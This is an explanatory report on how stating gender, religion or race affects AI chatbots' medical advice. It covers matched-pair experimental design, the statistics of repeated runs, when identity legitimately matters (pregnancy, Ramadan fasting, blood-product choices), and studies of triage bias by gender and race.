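# Whether stating gender, religion or another identity changes the medical advice of AI chatbots, and how users judge that advice

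## How people put medical questions to chatbots, and how researchers test for the effect of identity

An AI chatbot answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a system that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and then train further to give useful replies. Many people ask chatbots medical questions, and some mention their gender, religion or another identity when they do. The model's reply can depend on any of the text it receives, so a phrase such as "I'm a 45-year-old Muslim woman", included with a list of symptoms, can affect the medical advice.

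Stating an identity can change the advice, and sometimes it should, since age and sex affect the likelihood of many diseases. A difference in advice is *warranted variation* if the medical facts or the person's own values justify it, and *unwarranted variation* if neither does. Before classifying a difference, researchers have to establish that the stated identity caused it.

### How many people ask, and which products they use

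The largest figures are OpenAI's own counts of people who ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported over 230 million in January, and *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported more than 300 million six months later. "Wellness" is a broad term, so these counts can include people asking about a gym routine as well as people asking about chest pain.

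Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyzed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of US volunteers shared, covering a year up to June 2026. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of them, more than any other subject, and 49% of the panel had at least one conversation that touched on it.

Surveys of American adults give somewhat different figures for how many use AI for health because they ask about different periods. In June 2026, 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. The health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. A quarter of all adults told Pew that they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to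 see a doctor. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider in the previous 30 days because of what the AI had told them.

Several of the groups that researchers worry about are especially likely to use chatbots for health information. Pew found that 39% of Hispanic adults and 35% of Black adults do so, compared with 29% of white adults. The share was 56% among Asian adults, whom Pew surveyed only in English. But lower-income adults were less likely than upper-income adults to use chatbots this way in Pew's data (28% compared with 48%), although KFF found little difference by income in monthly use.

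People mostly ask medical questions in general-purpose chatbots. Among US consumers who use AI for health information, 84% use ChatGPT and 49% use Google's Gemini, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*. In January 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of early users access to ChatGPT Health, a separate space where they could connect medical records and fitness apps. It found that people with access held more than 70% of their health conversations outside that space. In July it merged the product into ordinary ChatGPT as Health in ChatGPT and began offering it to all adult US users. Microsoft has a rival product, Copilot Health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*. OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT Health was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but a quarter of American adults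 say they use chatbots for such purposes.

### How identity gets into the question

The simplest way for users to reveal their identity to a chatbot is to state it in their message. For example, "I'm a 45-year-old Muslim woman and my chest has felt tight since this morning" gives the user's age, religion and sex along with the symptom. A *stated identity* is a demographic detail that the user or a case description gives in words.

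The user may also have stated their identity weeks earlier. ChatGPT can form memories from health conversations and use them to personalise later ones. The January version also accepted standing instructions for health chats and could draw on a user's other conversations. Users who connect their medical records add medications, conditions and test results, and can enter family history by hand. The model receives such material along with the new question. A woman who mentioned her religion in March may therefore get an answer in May that partly depends on it, even if she asks only about a headache. ChatGPT asks permission before it uses connected records, unless the user has chosen to always allow it, whereas memory is controlled by an on-off setting.

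Sometimes a clinician enters a description of the patient into an AI tool, without the patient having a say in the wording. These descriptions conventionally open with age and sex, and some add race, as in "A 45-year-old Black woman presents with chest tightness." OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which 66% of US physicians had used AI for at least one purpose in 2024, and 12% for help with a diagnosis. The same document describes software that drafts visit notes, so the text a clinician enters into one AI tool may have been generated by another.

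A model can also use writing style or earlier conversation to guess an identity that nobody has stated. Testing the effect of this *inferred identity* requires a different experimental design, because the prompt has no identity phrase to swap.

### The matched-pair experiment

Comparing the answers that men and women received in real conversations would show little about the effect of gender itself, because men and women ask about different complaints and word them differently, and wording alone can change the advice. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, reports a case from Andrew Bean of Oxford University, whose team had volunteers consult chatbots about invented illnesses. Two people described the same scenario, which involved a life-threatening condition. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" and received advice to go to the emergency room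 at once, while the other left those words out and received advice to take aspirin and stay at home.

The missing words mattered medically because a worst-ever headache is a recognised warning sign of bleeding around the brain. If one volunteer had been a man and the other a woman, an observer could easily have blamed gender for the difference.

Researchers test for the effect of identity with a *matched pair*, two prompts with the same medical content that differ only in the stated identity.

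1. Fix the medical content. The researcher writes one case, with symptoms, their duration, the history and any test results, and leaves all of it alone from then on.
2. Change one phrase. "I'm a 45-year-old man" becomes "I'm a 45-year-old woman". A good design adds a version with no identity at all. With only the man's and the woman's versions, a gap between them could mean that one answer became more cautious or that the other became less so.
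3. Run each version many times, each time in a fresh conversation with memory off. It helps to mix the order, so that if the company updates its model halfway through, the update touches every version alike.
4. Compare the answers. The researcher counts how often each version leads to a given recommendation, and sets the difference beside the difference that chance alone would produce.

Changing only the patient's identity in a prompt is difficult. Changing a man to a woman in a long case means changing every pronoun. Adding "Muslim" to a prompt that didn't mention religion also makes the prompt longer, so there is reason to compare "Muslim" with "Christian" as well as with no stated religion. Some medical details, such as pregnancy, can't be kept when a woman is changed to a man.

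Two design choices affect what a result means, and the first is the voice of the prompt. Much of the research uses *vignettes*, short patient cases written as test material, usually in the third person and in a clinician's vocabulary, sometimes with examination findings and laboratory values. A first-person question from a worried user typically has none of that, leaves out things a doctor would have asked about, and calls for a reply to the patient instead of to a colleague. An effect found with vignettes may be larger, smaller or absent with first-person questions, and only a first-person test can show which. When Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai and his colleagues tested ChatGPT's *triage*, the judgement of how urgently a person needs care, OpenAI objected that the test did not represent how people use the product, as Riddle reports.

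Researchers also choose the form of the answer. In a forced choice, the prompt ends with a fixed list (emergency room now, doctor within a day, doctor within a week, care at home) and the model must pick one. This makes the results easy to count and small shifts easy to see. But hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help in that form, and a forced choice can make a difference look bigger than it would seem to a user. If two options are nearly tied, an irrelevant word can switch the answer from one to the other, whereas a free reply would have mentioned both.

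Free-text answers are closer to real use and can reveal differences in tone, length or follow-up questions. Someone has to read each answer and decide what it recommends. That reader should not know which identity the prompt contained, but the answers often repeat it in their opening words, so the researcher has to remove it first.

### Why one run is not enough

A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt because the software chooses each word partly at random, using probabilities the model assigns. A different word early on can change the rest of the reply. For example, a model might recommend the emergency room in 65% of runs regardless of the patient's gender. If a researcher runs the man's version once and the woman's version once, the two recommendations will still differ nearly half the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 0.46).

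Repeated runs turn this into a problem of counting. Take an invented example. A researcher runs each version 100 times, and "go to the emergency room" comes up in 60 runs for the man and 70 for the woman. The gap is 10 percentage points. To judge how far chance could have moved it, the researcher computes the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much the gap would typically wobble if one repeated the whole experiment:

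√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 0.067

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 13 points on either side, so the *95% confidence interval* runs from about −3 to +23 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and built an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. This interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no effect of gender. But they are equally compatible with a large gap of 20 points, so researchers would be wrong to conclude that the chatbot treats men and women alike.

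With 1,000 runs of each version and the same percentages, the interval shrinks to about 6 to 14 points, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference. Ten times as many runs only narrows the interval to about a third of its width, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

Many papers report an *odds ratio* instead of a gap in points. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. The odds are 70/30, or 2.33, for the woman and 60/40, or 1.5, for the man. The odds ratio is therefore 2.33/1.5, or about 1.56. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

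| Runs of each version | Gap in points | 95% interval for the gap | Odds ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | −3 to +23 | 1.56 | 0.87 to 2.79 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6 to 14 | 1.56 | 1.29 to 1.87 |

The woman is 17% more likely to hear the advice (70% against 60%), though readers easily take the odds ratio of 1.56 to mean 56% more likely. Without the underlying percentages, an odds ratio also shows little about how many people would get different advice. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 50% to 67% both give an odds ratio of about 2, but the first changes the advice for one person in a hundred and the second for seventeen.

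A thousand runs of a single chest-pain case can give a precise estimate of how stating an identity changes a chatbot's advice for that case, but they don't show whether the same difference would appear for a headache or a rash. Researchers need many cases to draw conclusions about medical advice in general. If they treat 100 runs on each of 10 cases as 1,000 separate patients, their confidence intervals will be too narrow.

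The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by luck. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if one at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time with no real effect. In the 100-run example, the figure is about 14%, so the gap is not significant. A study that makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, with no real effect in any of them, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). A study of ten identities, four models and three kinds of advice makes 120 comparisons, and about six would look significant by luck even if identity had no effect.

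Researchers therefore apply a *correction for multiple comparisons*. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so 120 comparisons lower it from 5% to about 0.04%. The 1,000-run gap in the example would easily meet this stricter threshold. Because the Bonferroni correction can make researchers miss real effects, some prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results they call significant.

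### A control edit from 2023

Besides varying at random, a model's answer may change when someone replaces one harmless word with another. Researchers who change "man" to "woman" and get a different answer have to rule out that the change in wording alone caused the difference.

In *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine*, an early attempt to test for the effect of identity, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2023) took 100 questions from the US medical licensing exam. According to two medical professionals, the correct answers do not depend on the patient's sex, ethnicity or sexual orientation. A program removed the words that revealed gender and then inserted different identities in turn, so that "a 23-year-old patient" became a Black patient, a bisexual patient or an Asian male. Adding names and combinations of identities brought the total to 16,700 questions, each with four possible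 answers. Because identity should not have mattered, the researchers counted any change of answer as unwarranted.

As a control, the researchers replaced "patient" with "person" in the first sentence of each neutral question. This changed 2% of the answers in each of the two main systems they tested. Identity edits changed up to 15% of answers in QAGNN, which consults a database of linked medical facts, and up to 23% in BioLinkBERT, which works from text alone. The 23% figure was for a label that combined a gender with homosexuality.

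The largest of these effects are well above the control's 2%, but the smaller ones are less certain. Stating only a gender changed six or seven answers in 100, and with so few questions the difference between six and two could be chance. Shaier and colleagues made more than 50 such comparisons and report no significance tests. The control also changes only one word, while a change of gender alters pronouns throughout the question, so part of the gap between 2% and 15% may come from the amount of text that changed.

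Their own data allow a fairer comparison, between labels of the same kind. Adding "heterosexual" to 100 questions changed 6 of BioLinkBERT's answers and 9 of QAGNN's, while adding "homosexual" changed 14 and 15. The size of the edit is hard to accept as the explanation, since both labels add one word, but with only 100 questions, chance could just about produce gaps this large. With names, most of the change seems to come from adding any name, whatever ethnicity it suggests. Typically white, Black and Asian names each changed 10.5% of QAGNN's answers, and typically Hispanic names changed 12.6%.

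The experiment also showed why accuracy is a poor measure of unequal treatment. Labelling the patient male changed six of QAGNN's answers and raised accuracy by two points, because more answers went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Labelling the patient white also changed six answers but lowered accuracy by four points. Accuracy stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would miss those changes.

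Both systems are now outdated, and neither was a chatbot. Each scored the four options and picked the highest, so the same text would normally get the same answer and repeated runs weren't needed. Both were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With accuracy that low, the top options presumably often had nearly equal scores, so a stray word could change the answer.

Later experiments tested chatbots and the text they write. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies published between 2021 and 2024. In one, Zack and colleagues examined how often GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging for patients of different races. In another, Amin and colleagues compared the reading level of radiology reports that chatbots had simplified. A four-option exam question could not have measured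 either outcome. Bean's team had real people write their own prompts, which meant the researchers no longer controlled the wording. Besides the control edit, a chatbot experiment also needs two separate batches of runs on an identical prompt, to show how large a gap arises when nothing has changed.

Omar and colleagues counted 22 of the 24 studies as having found bias, but their table lists three that found no significant or discernible bias, which would leave at most 21. They also warn that journals publish negative results less often. Seven of the 24 studies did not meet, or did not clearly meet, the review's criteria for handling confounding factors, which are other differences that could have produced the result. The studies measured bias in so many ways, from log-odds ratios to custom scales, that Omar and colleagues did not try to combine the results into a single estimate.

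## When a stated identity should change the advice and when it should not

A stated identity can justify different advice when it points to a difference in the person's biology, to their own values, or to how common a disease is among people like them. A change in advice for any other reason is unwarranted variation.

However, a stated identity is only a clue to a patient's circumstances. Most women are not pregnant at any given time, and many Muslims with diabetes do not fast, so a chatbot can go wrong by assuming that a patient is pregnant or fasting. It can also go wrong by overlooking the identity, for example by giving both patients in a matched pair the same answer when they need different advice.

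### Biology: pregnancy and kidney function

A chatbot is right to give a pregnant woman different advice from a man with the same blood pressure or blood sugar. ACE inhibitors, a common class of blood pressure drugs, can injure or kill a developing fetus. The US Food and Drug Administration requires its most prominent kind of warning on their labels, with instructions to stop the drug as soon as a pregnancy is discovered. *Facilitating Positive Health Behaviors and Well-being to Improve Health Outcomes* (2026), part of the American Diabetes Association's yearly standards of care, does not recommend very-low-carbohydrate eating plans during pregnancy.

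When a chatbot gives advice about ACE inhibitors, the relevant fact is pregnancy, not gender. A 70-year-old woman has no pregnancy-related reason to avoid them, and a transgender man may have one. If a 30-year-old woman asks about blood pressure drugs without mentioning pregnancy, the chatbot should ask whether she is or might become pregnant. Steering all women towards other drugs would deny many of them a good treatment for no reason.

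For about two decades, laboratories treated race as a biological fact when estimating kidney function. Doctors judge kidney function by how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring that directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. The standard 2009 formula also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the research behind it had, on average, faster filtration than other participants with the same creatinine level.

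The multiplier raised Black patients' estimated kidney function. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate falls to 20. A white patient with an estimate of 18 qualified, but a Black patient with the same creatinine level, age and sex had an estimate of 20.9 and did not.

In 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that leaves out race. The US transplant network later required hospitals to find Black patients whose waiting time had started late because of the old formula and to credit them with the lost time.

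The average difference in the data was real, and the new formula slightly underestimates filtration in Black patients and slightly overestimates it in others. The task force still rejected the multiplier because race is a social category that covers people of very different ancestry and build, and nobody had established what biological cause explained the difference. It also urged wider use of cystatin C, a blood marker that depends less on muscle and so gives doctors a better measurement of the individual patient.

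A chatbot that still applies the multiplier produces unwarranted variation, even though a 2015 textbook would support using it. Models learn from text written before and after the change, so the old formula is a likely source of error.

### The person's own values: fasting, blood and pork

During Ramadan, observant Muslims take no food or drink from dawn to dusk for 29 or 30 days. Someone who injects their usual dose of insulin while fasting can develop dangerously low blood sugar. *Facilitating Positive Health Behaviors and Well-being to Improve Health Outcomes* suggests cutting the insulin for the meal before the fast by 35–50% and keeping the dose of metformin, a common diabetes tablet, the same. Across the studies in *A Systematic Review of Insulin Management Recommendations to Improve Glycemic Control*, reducing total daily insulin by 25–40% lowered the average rate of low blood sugar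 from 22.5% to 4.5%.

Doctors first need to know whether fasting is safe for the patient. *The 2026 Update of the IDF-DAR Risk Calculator for Fasting* (Afandi, Suliman and colleagues) describes a points system diabetes specialists developed for this. A score of up to 3 means low risk, 3.5 to 6 means moderate risk, and anything higher means high risk.

Take a 38-year-old Muslim woman who has had type 2 diabetes for 12 years and injects a standard long-acting insulin once a day. Her A1C, a measure of average blood sugar, is 8%. She checks her blood sugar as advised, has had no recent episodes of low blood sugar and has no other complications, but nobody has taught her how to fast safely. If she fasts for less than 16 hours a day, her score is:

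- 0.5 for the 12 years of diabetes
- 1 for the insulin
- 0.5 for the A1C
- 1 for the missing education

Her score is 3, which still counts as low risk. If she were pregnant, it would be 9.5, and doctors would strongly advise her not to fast. Religion gives doctors a reason to work out the score, but it is not one of the 14 items in the calculator.

The system also pairs each level of risk with Islamic guidance. At low risk, fasting is generally obligatory. At moderate risk, it is preferred, but patients may be excused if health concerns arise. At high risk, Islamic rulings support an exemption. A chatbot can therefore tell a high-risk user that following medical advice need not conflict with their faith.

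Not everyone follows that advice. The systematic review reports that up to 43.9% of Muslims with high-risk diabetes fast, and Afandi and colleagues cite a Saudi study in which more than half did. Since a chatbot can't safely assume either choice, it should find out whether the person plans to fast, as the American Diabetes Association asks health professionals to do. If it told a Muslim user who was eating normally to cut their insulin, their blood sugar could rise too high.

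The usual assumption that Jehovah's Witnesses refuse red cells, plasma and platelets became outdated in 2026. *Anaesthesia and peri-operative care for Jehovah's Witnesses and patients who refuse blood* (2019), a guideline from Britain's Association of Anaesthetists, describes Witnesses as refusing transfusions of all three. On September 18, 2026, the religion's Governing Body announced in *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components* that Witnesses may follow their own conscience on whether to accept these components or white cells. They still refuse whole blood. *Jehovah’s Witnesses allow blood-derived products but keep ban on whole-blood transfusions* (WPLG, 2026) reports that this was the second revision of the policy that year.

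The change matters a great deal because hospitals mostly transfuse blood components rather than whole blood. A model that learned only the older rule might tell a Jehovah's Witness that their religion forbids red cell transfusions, when it now leaves the choice to them.

Sherwood Forest Hospitals' *Refusal of transfusion of blood and blood components policy* (2024) entitles every competent adult to refuse treatment for a good reason, a bad reason or none. But being a Jehovah's Witness does not prove that a patient refuses transfusion. NHS Scotland's *People Who Abstain From Blood and Blood Products* quotes a 1992 Court of Appeal judgment, which says that a doctor who knows a patient is a Witness but has no evidence of a refusal would avoid or postpone transfusion for as long as possible. If the transfusion is not urgent, NHS Scotland advises obtaining written evidence of the patient's refusal.

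When a Jehovah's Witness asks how to prepare for a hip replacement, a chatbot should also advise them to decide which blood products they accept, put that decision in writing, and ask the surgical team early about treating anaemia. If a Witness is bleeding heavily, the chatbot should be as quick to say "call an ambulance" as it would be for anyone else.

Medicines made from pigs raise a smaller version of the same problem. Manufacturers make heparin, a widely used blood thinner, from pig intestines, and some vaccines contain pig gelatine. The UK Health Security Agency explains in its guidance on vaccines and porcine gelatine that the children's nasal flu vaccine contains pig gelatine and that families who object can ask for an injection instead. Religious authorities differ on whether such products are forbidden. Some Muslim scholars say that processing changes gelatine enough to make it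 permissible, and Jewish dietary law does not generally apply to medicines that people don't swallow.

A chatbot that tells a Muslim parent the nasal vaccine contains pig gelatine and offers the injection instead is responding to values the parent may hold. If it advised the parent to skip the vaccine, it would be making the religious decision for them, and the child could go unprotected. Sometimes no alternative exists. The enzyme capsules doctors prescribe when a pancreas stops working properly come from pigs, so the chatbot can help by saying this and explaining what happens without treatment.

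A parent's religion should not change the advice they get about a sprained ankle. Some experiments add a religion to cases where it is irrelevant to test whether the models' advice changes.

### How common a disease is in a group

If a disease is twice as common in one group as in another, the same symptom is stronger grounds for suspecting it in the first group. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the size of the difference:

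odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more common a finding is in people who have the disease than in people who don't. If 2% of group A and 4% of group B have a disease, the starting odds are 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.0204 for A and 0.04/0.96 ≈ 0.0417 for B. A symptom with a likelihood ratio of 10 multiplies these odds by 10, to 0.204 and 0.417. Probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so a person with the symptom has a 17% chance of having the disease in group A and a 29% chance in group B.

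| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of disease, group A | Chance of disease, group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| One symptom | 10 | 17% | 29% | 12 |
| Several findings | 34 | 41% | 59% | 18 |
| Strong test result | 500 | 91% | 95% | 4 |

Before any evidence, a member of group B is twice as likely to have the disease as a member of the other group. After the strong test result, they are only 1.05 times as likely, so in relative terms, group membership matters less as evidence arrives. The gap in percentage points, however, grows while the diagnosis is still uncertain and shrinks once the evidence is strong.

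Whether the gap should change the advice depends on how likely the disease must be to justify acting. If a scan is worth its cost and risk once the chance of disease passes 20%, a person from group B with the symptom should have one and a person from group A should not. But for a heart attack, even a 2% chance is a good reason to go to the emergency room. People with the symptom in both groups are far above that threshold, so they should get the same advice.

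Some medical guidelines still use group differences. The American Diabetes Association recommends that doctors consider testing adults for diabetes if they have a body mass index of at least 25 and another risk factor. For Asian Americans, the body mass index threshold is 23, because they tend to develop diabetes at lower weights. Identity affects only who gets the test, and the diagnosis then depends on the result. In the kidney formula, race altered the result itself, so no later step corrected the error.

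Prevalence figures can also be wrong. If doctors overlook a disease in women, medical records will contain too few female cases, and anyone who starts from those records will underestimate women's risk, even if they apply Bayes' rule correctly.

### Whether models know the right prevalences

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (May 2026), Docking, Li and colleagues tested which patients two models associate with which diseases. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to write cases of 18 conditions in US patients. They used 10 wordings of the request for each condition and ran each wording 100 times per model, which produced 36,000 cases in total. They then compared the patients' race and gender with published US statistics.

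The models made far too many patients Black. For the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points above the US figure in o3-mini's cases and 31 points above it in DeepSeek-R1's. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. The models also exaggerated gender differences, usually by overrepresenting the gender that has the condition more often.

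The models could make these errors even if they had learned the correct prevalences. If 55% of people with a disease are women, a model that always writes about the most typical patient will make every patient a woman, a 45-point error. Docking and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also read a sample of 20 vignettes with the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before each one, and found phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no statistics. This suggests that the model used a rough association between group and disease, which is a poor basis for a calculation that needs numbers.

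If a model relied on such shares when giving advice, the effect could be large. The researchers illustrate their measure with a model that describes 60% of HIV patients as Black when the true share is 40%, which multiplies the relative prevalence by 2.25. With an error of that size, group B in the example above would seem 4.5 times as likely as group A to have the disease instead of twice as likely, and group B members with the symptom would seem to have about a 50% chance of having it instead of 29%.

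Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The vignettes also contain no advice, so only matched pairs can show whether a distorted picture of who gets a disease distorts recommendations.

### The case for using personal details

Chatbots can also do harm by not taking the person into account. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 conversations about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, and the researchers called a conversation high-risk if its lowest rating was 3 or less.

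In 5,657 of the conversations, the user had revealed lasting personal details in earlier chats. The researchers compiled these details into a profile and had Gemini rate the same replies again, this time for whether they were safe for that user. The share rated high-risk rose by 13–17 percentage points in every country, for example from 29.3% to 44.4% in India. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk were now rated high-risk. The share changed most for fitness advice, by 26–30 points, presumably because a workout that suits most people can injure someone who has just had surgery.

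Random variation in the ratings can't explain why 34–41% of scores fell and only 12–14% rose, since it would raise as many scores as it lowered. But the grading instructions allowed Gemini to take off a point for users with several vulnerabilities, which may have produced part of the drop, and no clinician checked the ratings. ChatGPT also may not have had access to the earlier chats when it replied.

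The result seems to be mostly about health history. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe missed details such as an ulcer, an operation or suicidal thoughts. Without the profiles, risk was about the same for men and women in three of the four countries, but in Nigeria 27.7% of women's conversations were high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's. With the profiles, ratings fell further for older users in most countries. The researchers attribute this to the illnesses and medicines those users had disclosed, not to ChatGPT treating them differently.

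However, the profiles could also include religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and income, and the researchers did not separately rate replies based on only the medical details or only the demographic ones. So although the study is good evidence that a chatbot should remember that a user has an ulcer, it provides little evidence that a chatbot should adjust its advice because the user is Muslim or poor.

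Leaving out identity also has a drawback, because the answer may still suit some people better than others. Levy, Sanchez Karver and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Biases in Context-Dependent Health Questions*, tested this with 187 questions on sexual and reproductive health whose answers depend on age, sex or US state. They put each question to GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, first with no personal details and then with different ones added.

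When a question depended on sex, annotators judged GPT-3.5's general answer correct for women 98% of the time and for men 84%. When a question depended on age, they judged the general answer correct for 25-year-olds 97% of the time and for 70-year-olds 67%. Many of the questions came from Planned Parenthood, whose blog deals mainly with women's health, so the gap between the sexes might be smaller or reversed on other subjects.

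The researchers had to label the age questions themselves because the healthcare workers they recruited online shared some of the models' assumptions, such as not associating pregnancy with people over 40. Newer models may do better. *HealMed* (2026), a test in nine languages, found problems with demographic fit in under 3% of open-ended replies, but its questions were not chosen to depend on identity.

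### The case for ignoring identity

Most medical questions don't depend on the user's religion or race. A model that can't reliably tell when these matter might make fewer mistakes by ignoring them. In Shaier and colleagues' experiment, irrelevant identities changed some of the answers, which suggests that models can't always tell. The vignettes of Docking and colleagues suggest that models can exaggerate even real differences between groups.

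Ignoring identity would also protect privacy. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that using a profile for safety means reading and keeping more personal information, and suggest profiles that stay on the user's device or expire. Levy and colleagues argue for answers that cover every group, so that people can get help with sensitive questions without revealing who they are.

Giving every possible answer works well when a question has only two or three, but it works badly for insulin. A complete answer would have to cover people who fast and people who don't, several kinds of insulin, pregnancy and kidney disease, and a worried reader would have to find the right combination. Some researchers have tried removing identity from the prompt as a remedy, but the chatbot would then have no reason to mention fasting to someone who doesn't know that insulin doses need to change during a fast.

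In most of the hard cases, the chatbot can use the identity to decide what to ask and then base its advice on the reply. It can ask "Are you planning to fast?" or "Which blood products would you accept?" instead of guessing from the user's religion. If the user doesn't reply, the chatbot can give both versions of the advice and say when each applies.

In a matched-pair experiment, a chatbot might ask a Muslim with diabetes about fasting but not ask a Christian with the same condition. That difference is good care, but a researcher who counts every difference as bias will count it as an error. Researchers can avoid this by choosing cases in which clinicians agree that identity is irrelevant, as Shaier and colleagues did, or by having clinicians judge each difference without knowing which model produced it.

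## Gender and race: how urgently users are told to seek care

If a chatbot sends only one of two people with the same symptoms to hospital, the other may get care too late. Several research teams have tested whether changing a patient's stated gender or race changes how urgently chatbots tell them to seek care. Some found worse advice for women, and others found no significant difference. Much of the disagreement comes from how they designed their tests.

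### Gender swaps compared with typing errors

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of changing a patient's gender with the effect of edits with no medical meaning. The study used 147 health questions posted on Reddit and 61 invented cancer patients, each with a message to the oncologist. It left out cases in which gender matters medically, such as prostate cancer.

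They edited each case in nine ways. One edit swapped the patient's gender and another removed it. Two changed the tone, one by adding hedges such as "maybe" and the other by adding colourful expressions such as "wow" and "good heavens". The other five changed only the typing, by adding typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or by putting the text in all capitals or all lower case.

OpenAI's GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and a medical model called Palmyra-Med each answered every version three times in free text. The smaller Llama model then labelled each answer by whether it advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or have a test or referral. The researchers also reran the original text to measure how often the advice changed by chance, and the table gives the increase over that rate in percentage points. A "wrong switch" is a change to self-care for a patient who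 clinicians said needed more than that.

| Edit | Self-care advice changed | Wrong switch to self-care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hedging | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Swapping the gender changed the self-care advice in about 8 more cases out of 100 than rerunning the original text did, and adding typos changed it in about 7 more than the rerun. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the two effects are too close to tell apart. Wrong switches to self-care were more common after a gender swap than after typos, but putting everything in lower case had nearly the same effect as the swap. The experiment is therefore good evidence that irrelevant edits change medical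 advice, but it only weakly supports the claim that gender matters more than other edits.

A supplementary run with the models' randomness turned off seems to point the other way. In that run, swapping the gender changed 32.5% of self-care recommendations, more than any other edit, while typos and capitals changed 24–25%. But the same table lists a 24% change for the unedited text, a value assumed to be zero elsewhere in the paper, so these figures are hard to interpret.

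The swap figures also combine cases changed from male to female with cases changed from female to male, so they don't show which gender gets worse advice. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore compared female patients' cases with male patients' cases. After most edits, the models' advice about visiting a clinician changed more often for women, and the models more often failed to recommend a visit when a woman needed one. Their self-care advice varied more for men, but wrong self-care advice increased more for women. When extra spaces were added, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

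The women's and men's cases describe different people with different complaints, so these comparisons are not matched pairs. If the women's cases were closer calls between home care and a clinic visit, any edit would change the advice in more of them than in the men's cases, even if gender had no effect on the models' advice.

The researchers also removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. They found similar gaps between the patients each model guessed were female and those it guessed were male. But even the best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time, so the "female" group must have included many men.

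In the cancer cases, GPT-4 never recommended urgent action for a patient it had guessed was female. GPT-4 may give less urgent advice to people it takes for women, or it may guess "male" when a case sounds urgent. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to vary the gender cues while keeping the illness the same, which they can do by putting the cues in a user's chat history.

### The ChatGPT Health test

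A team at Mount Sinai began testing ChatGPT Health's triage two days after OpenAI launched the product in January 2026. The team published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). This is the test that OpenAI said did not represent how people use the product.

The team wrote 30 scenarios across 21 medical fields. Each came in two forms, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs, which made 60 vignettes. Three physicians used published guidelines to decide how urgent each was:

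- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

For half of the vignettes the physicians settled on a single correct level, and for the other half they accepted two neighbouring levels.

Each vignette then went to ChatGPT Health in 16 versions, one for each combination of four details: man or woman, Black or no stated race, with or without a reassuring comment from family or friends, and with or without a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance. The 60 vignettes produced 960 answers, each from a new conversation.

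The prompt was in the first person. It opened with a request for help understanding how urgently to act, followed by a description of the user, such as "I'm a 36-year-old Black woman", and the symptoms and history. It also included instructions for ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, give a short explanation, and choose one of the four letters even if it would normally ask questions first.

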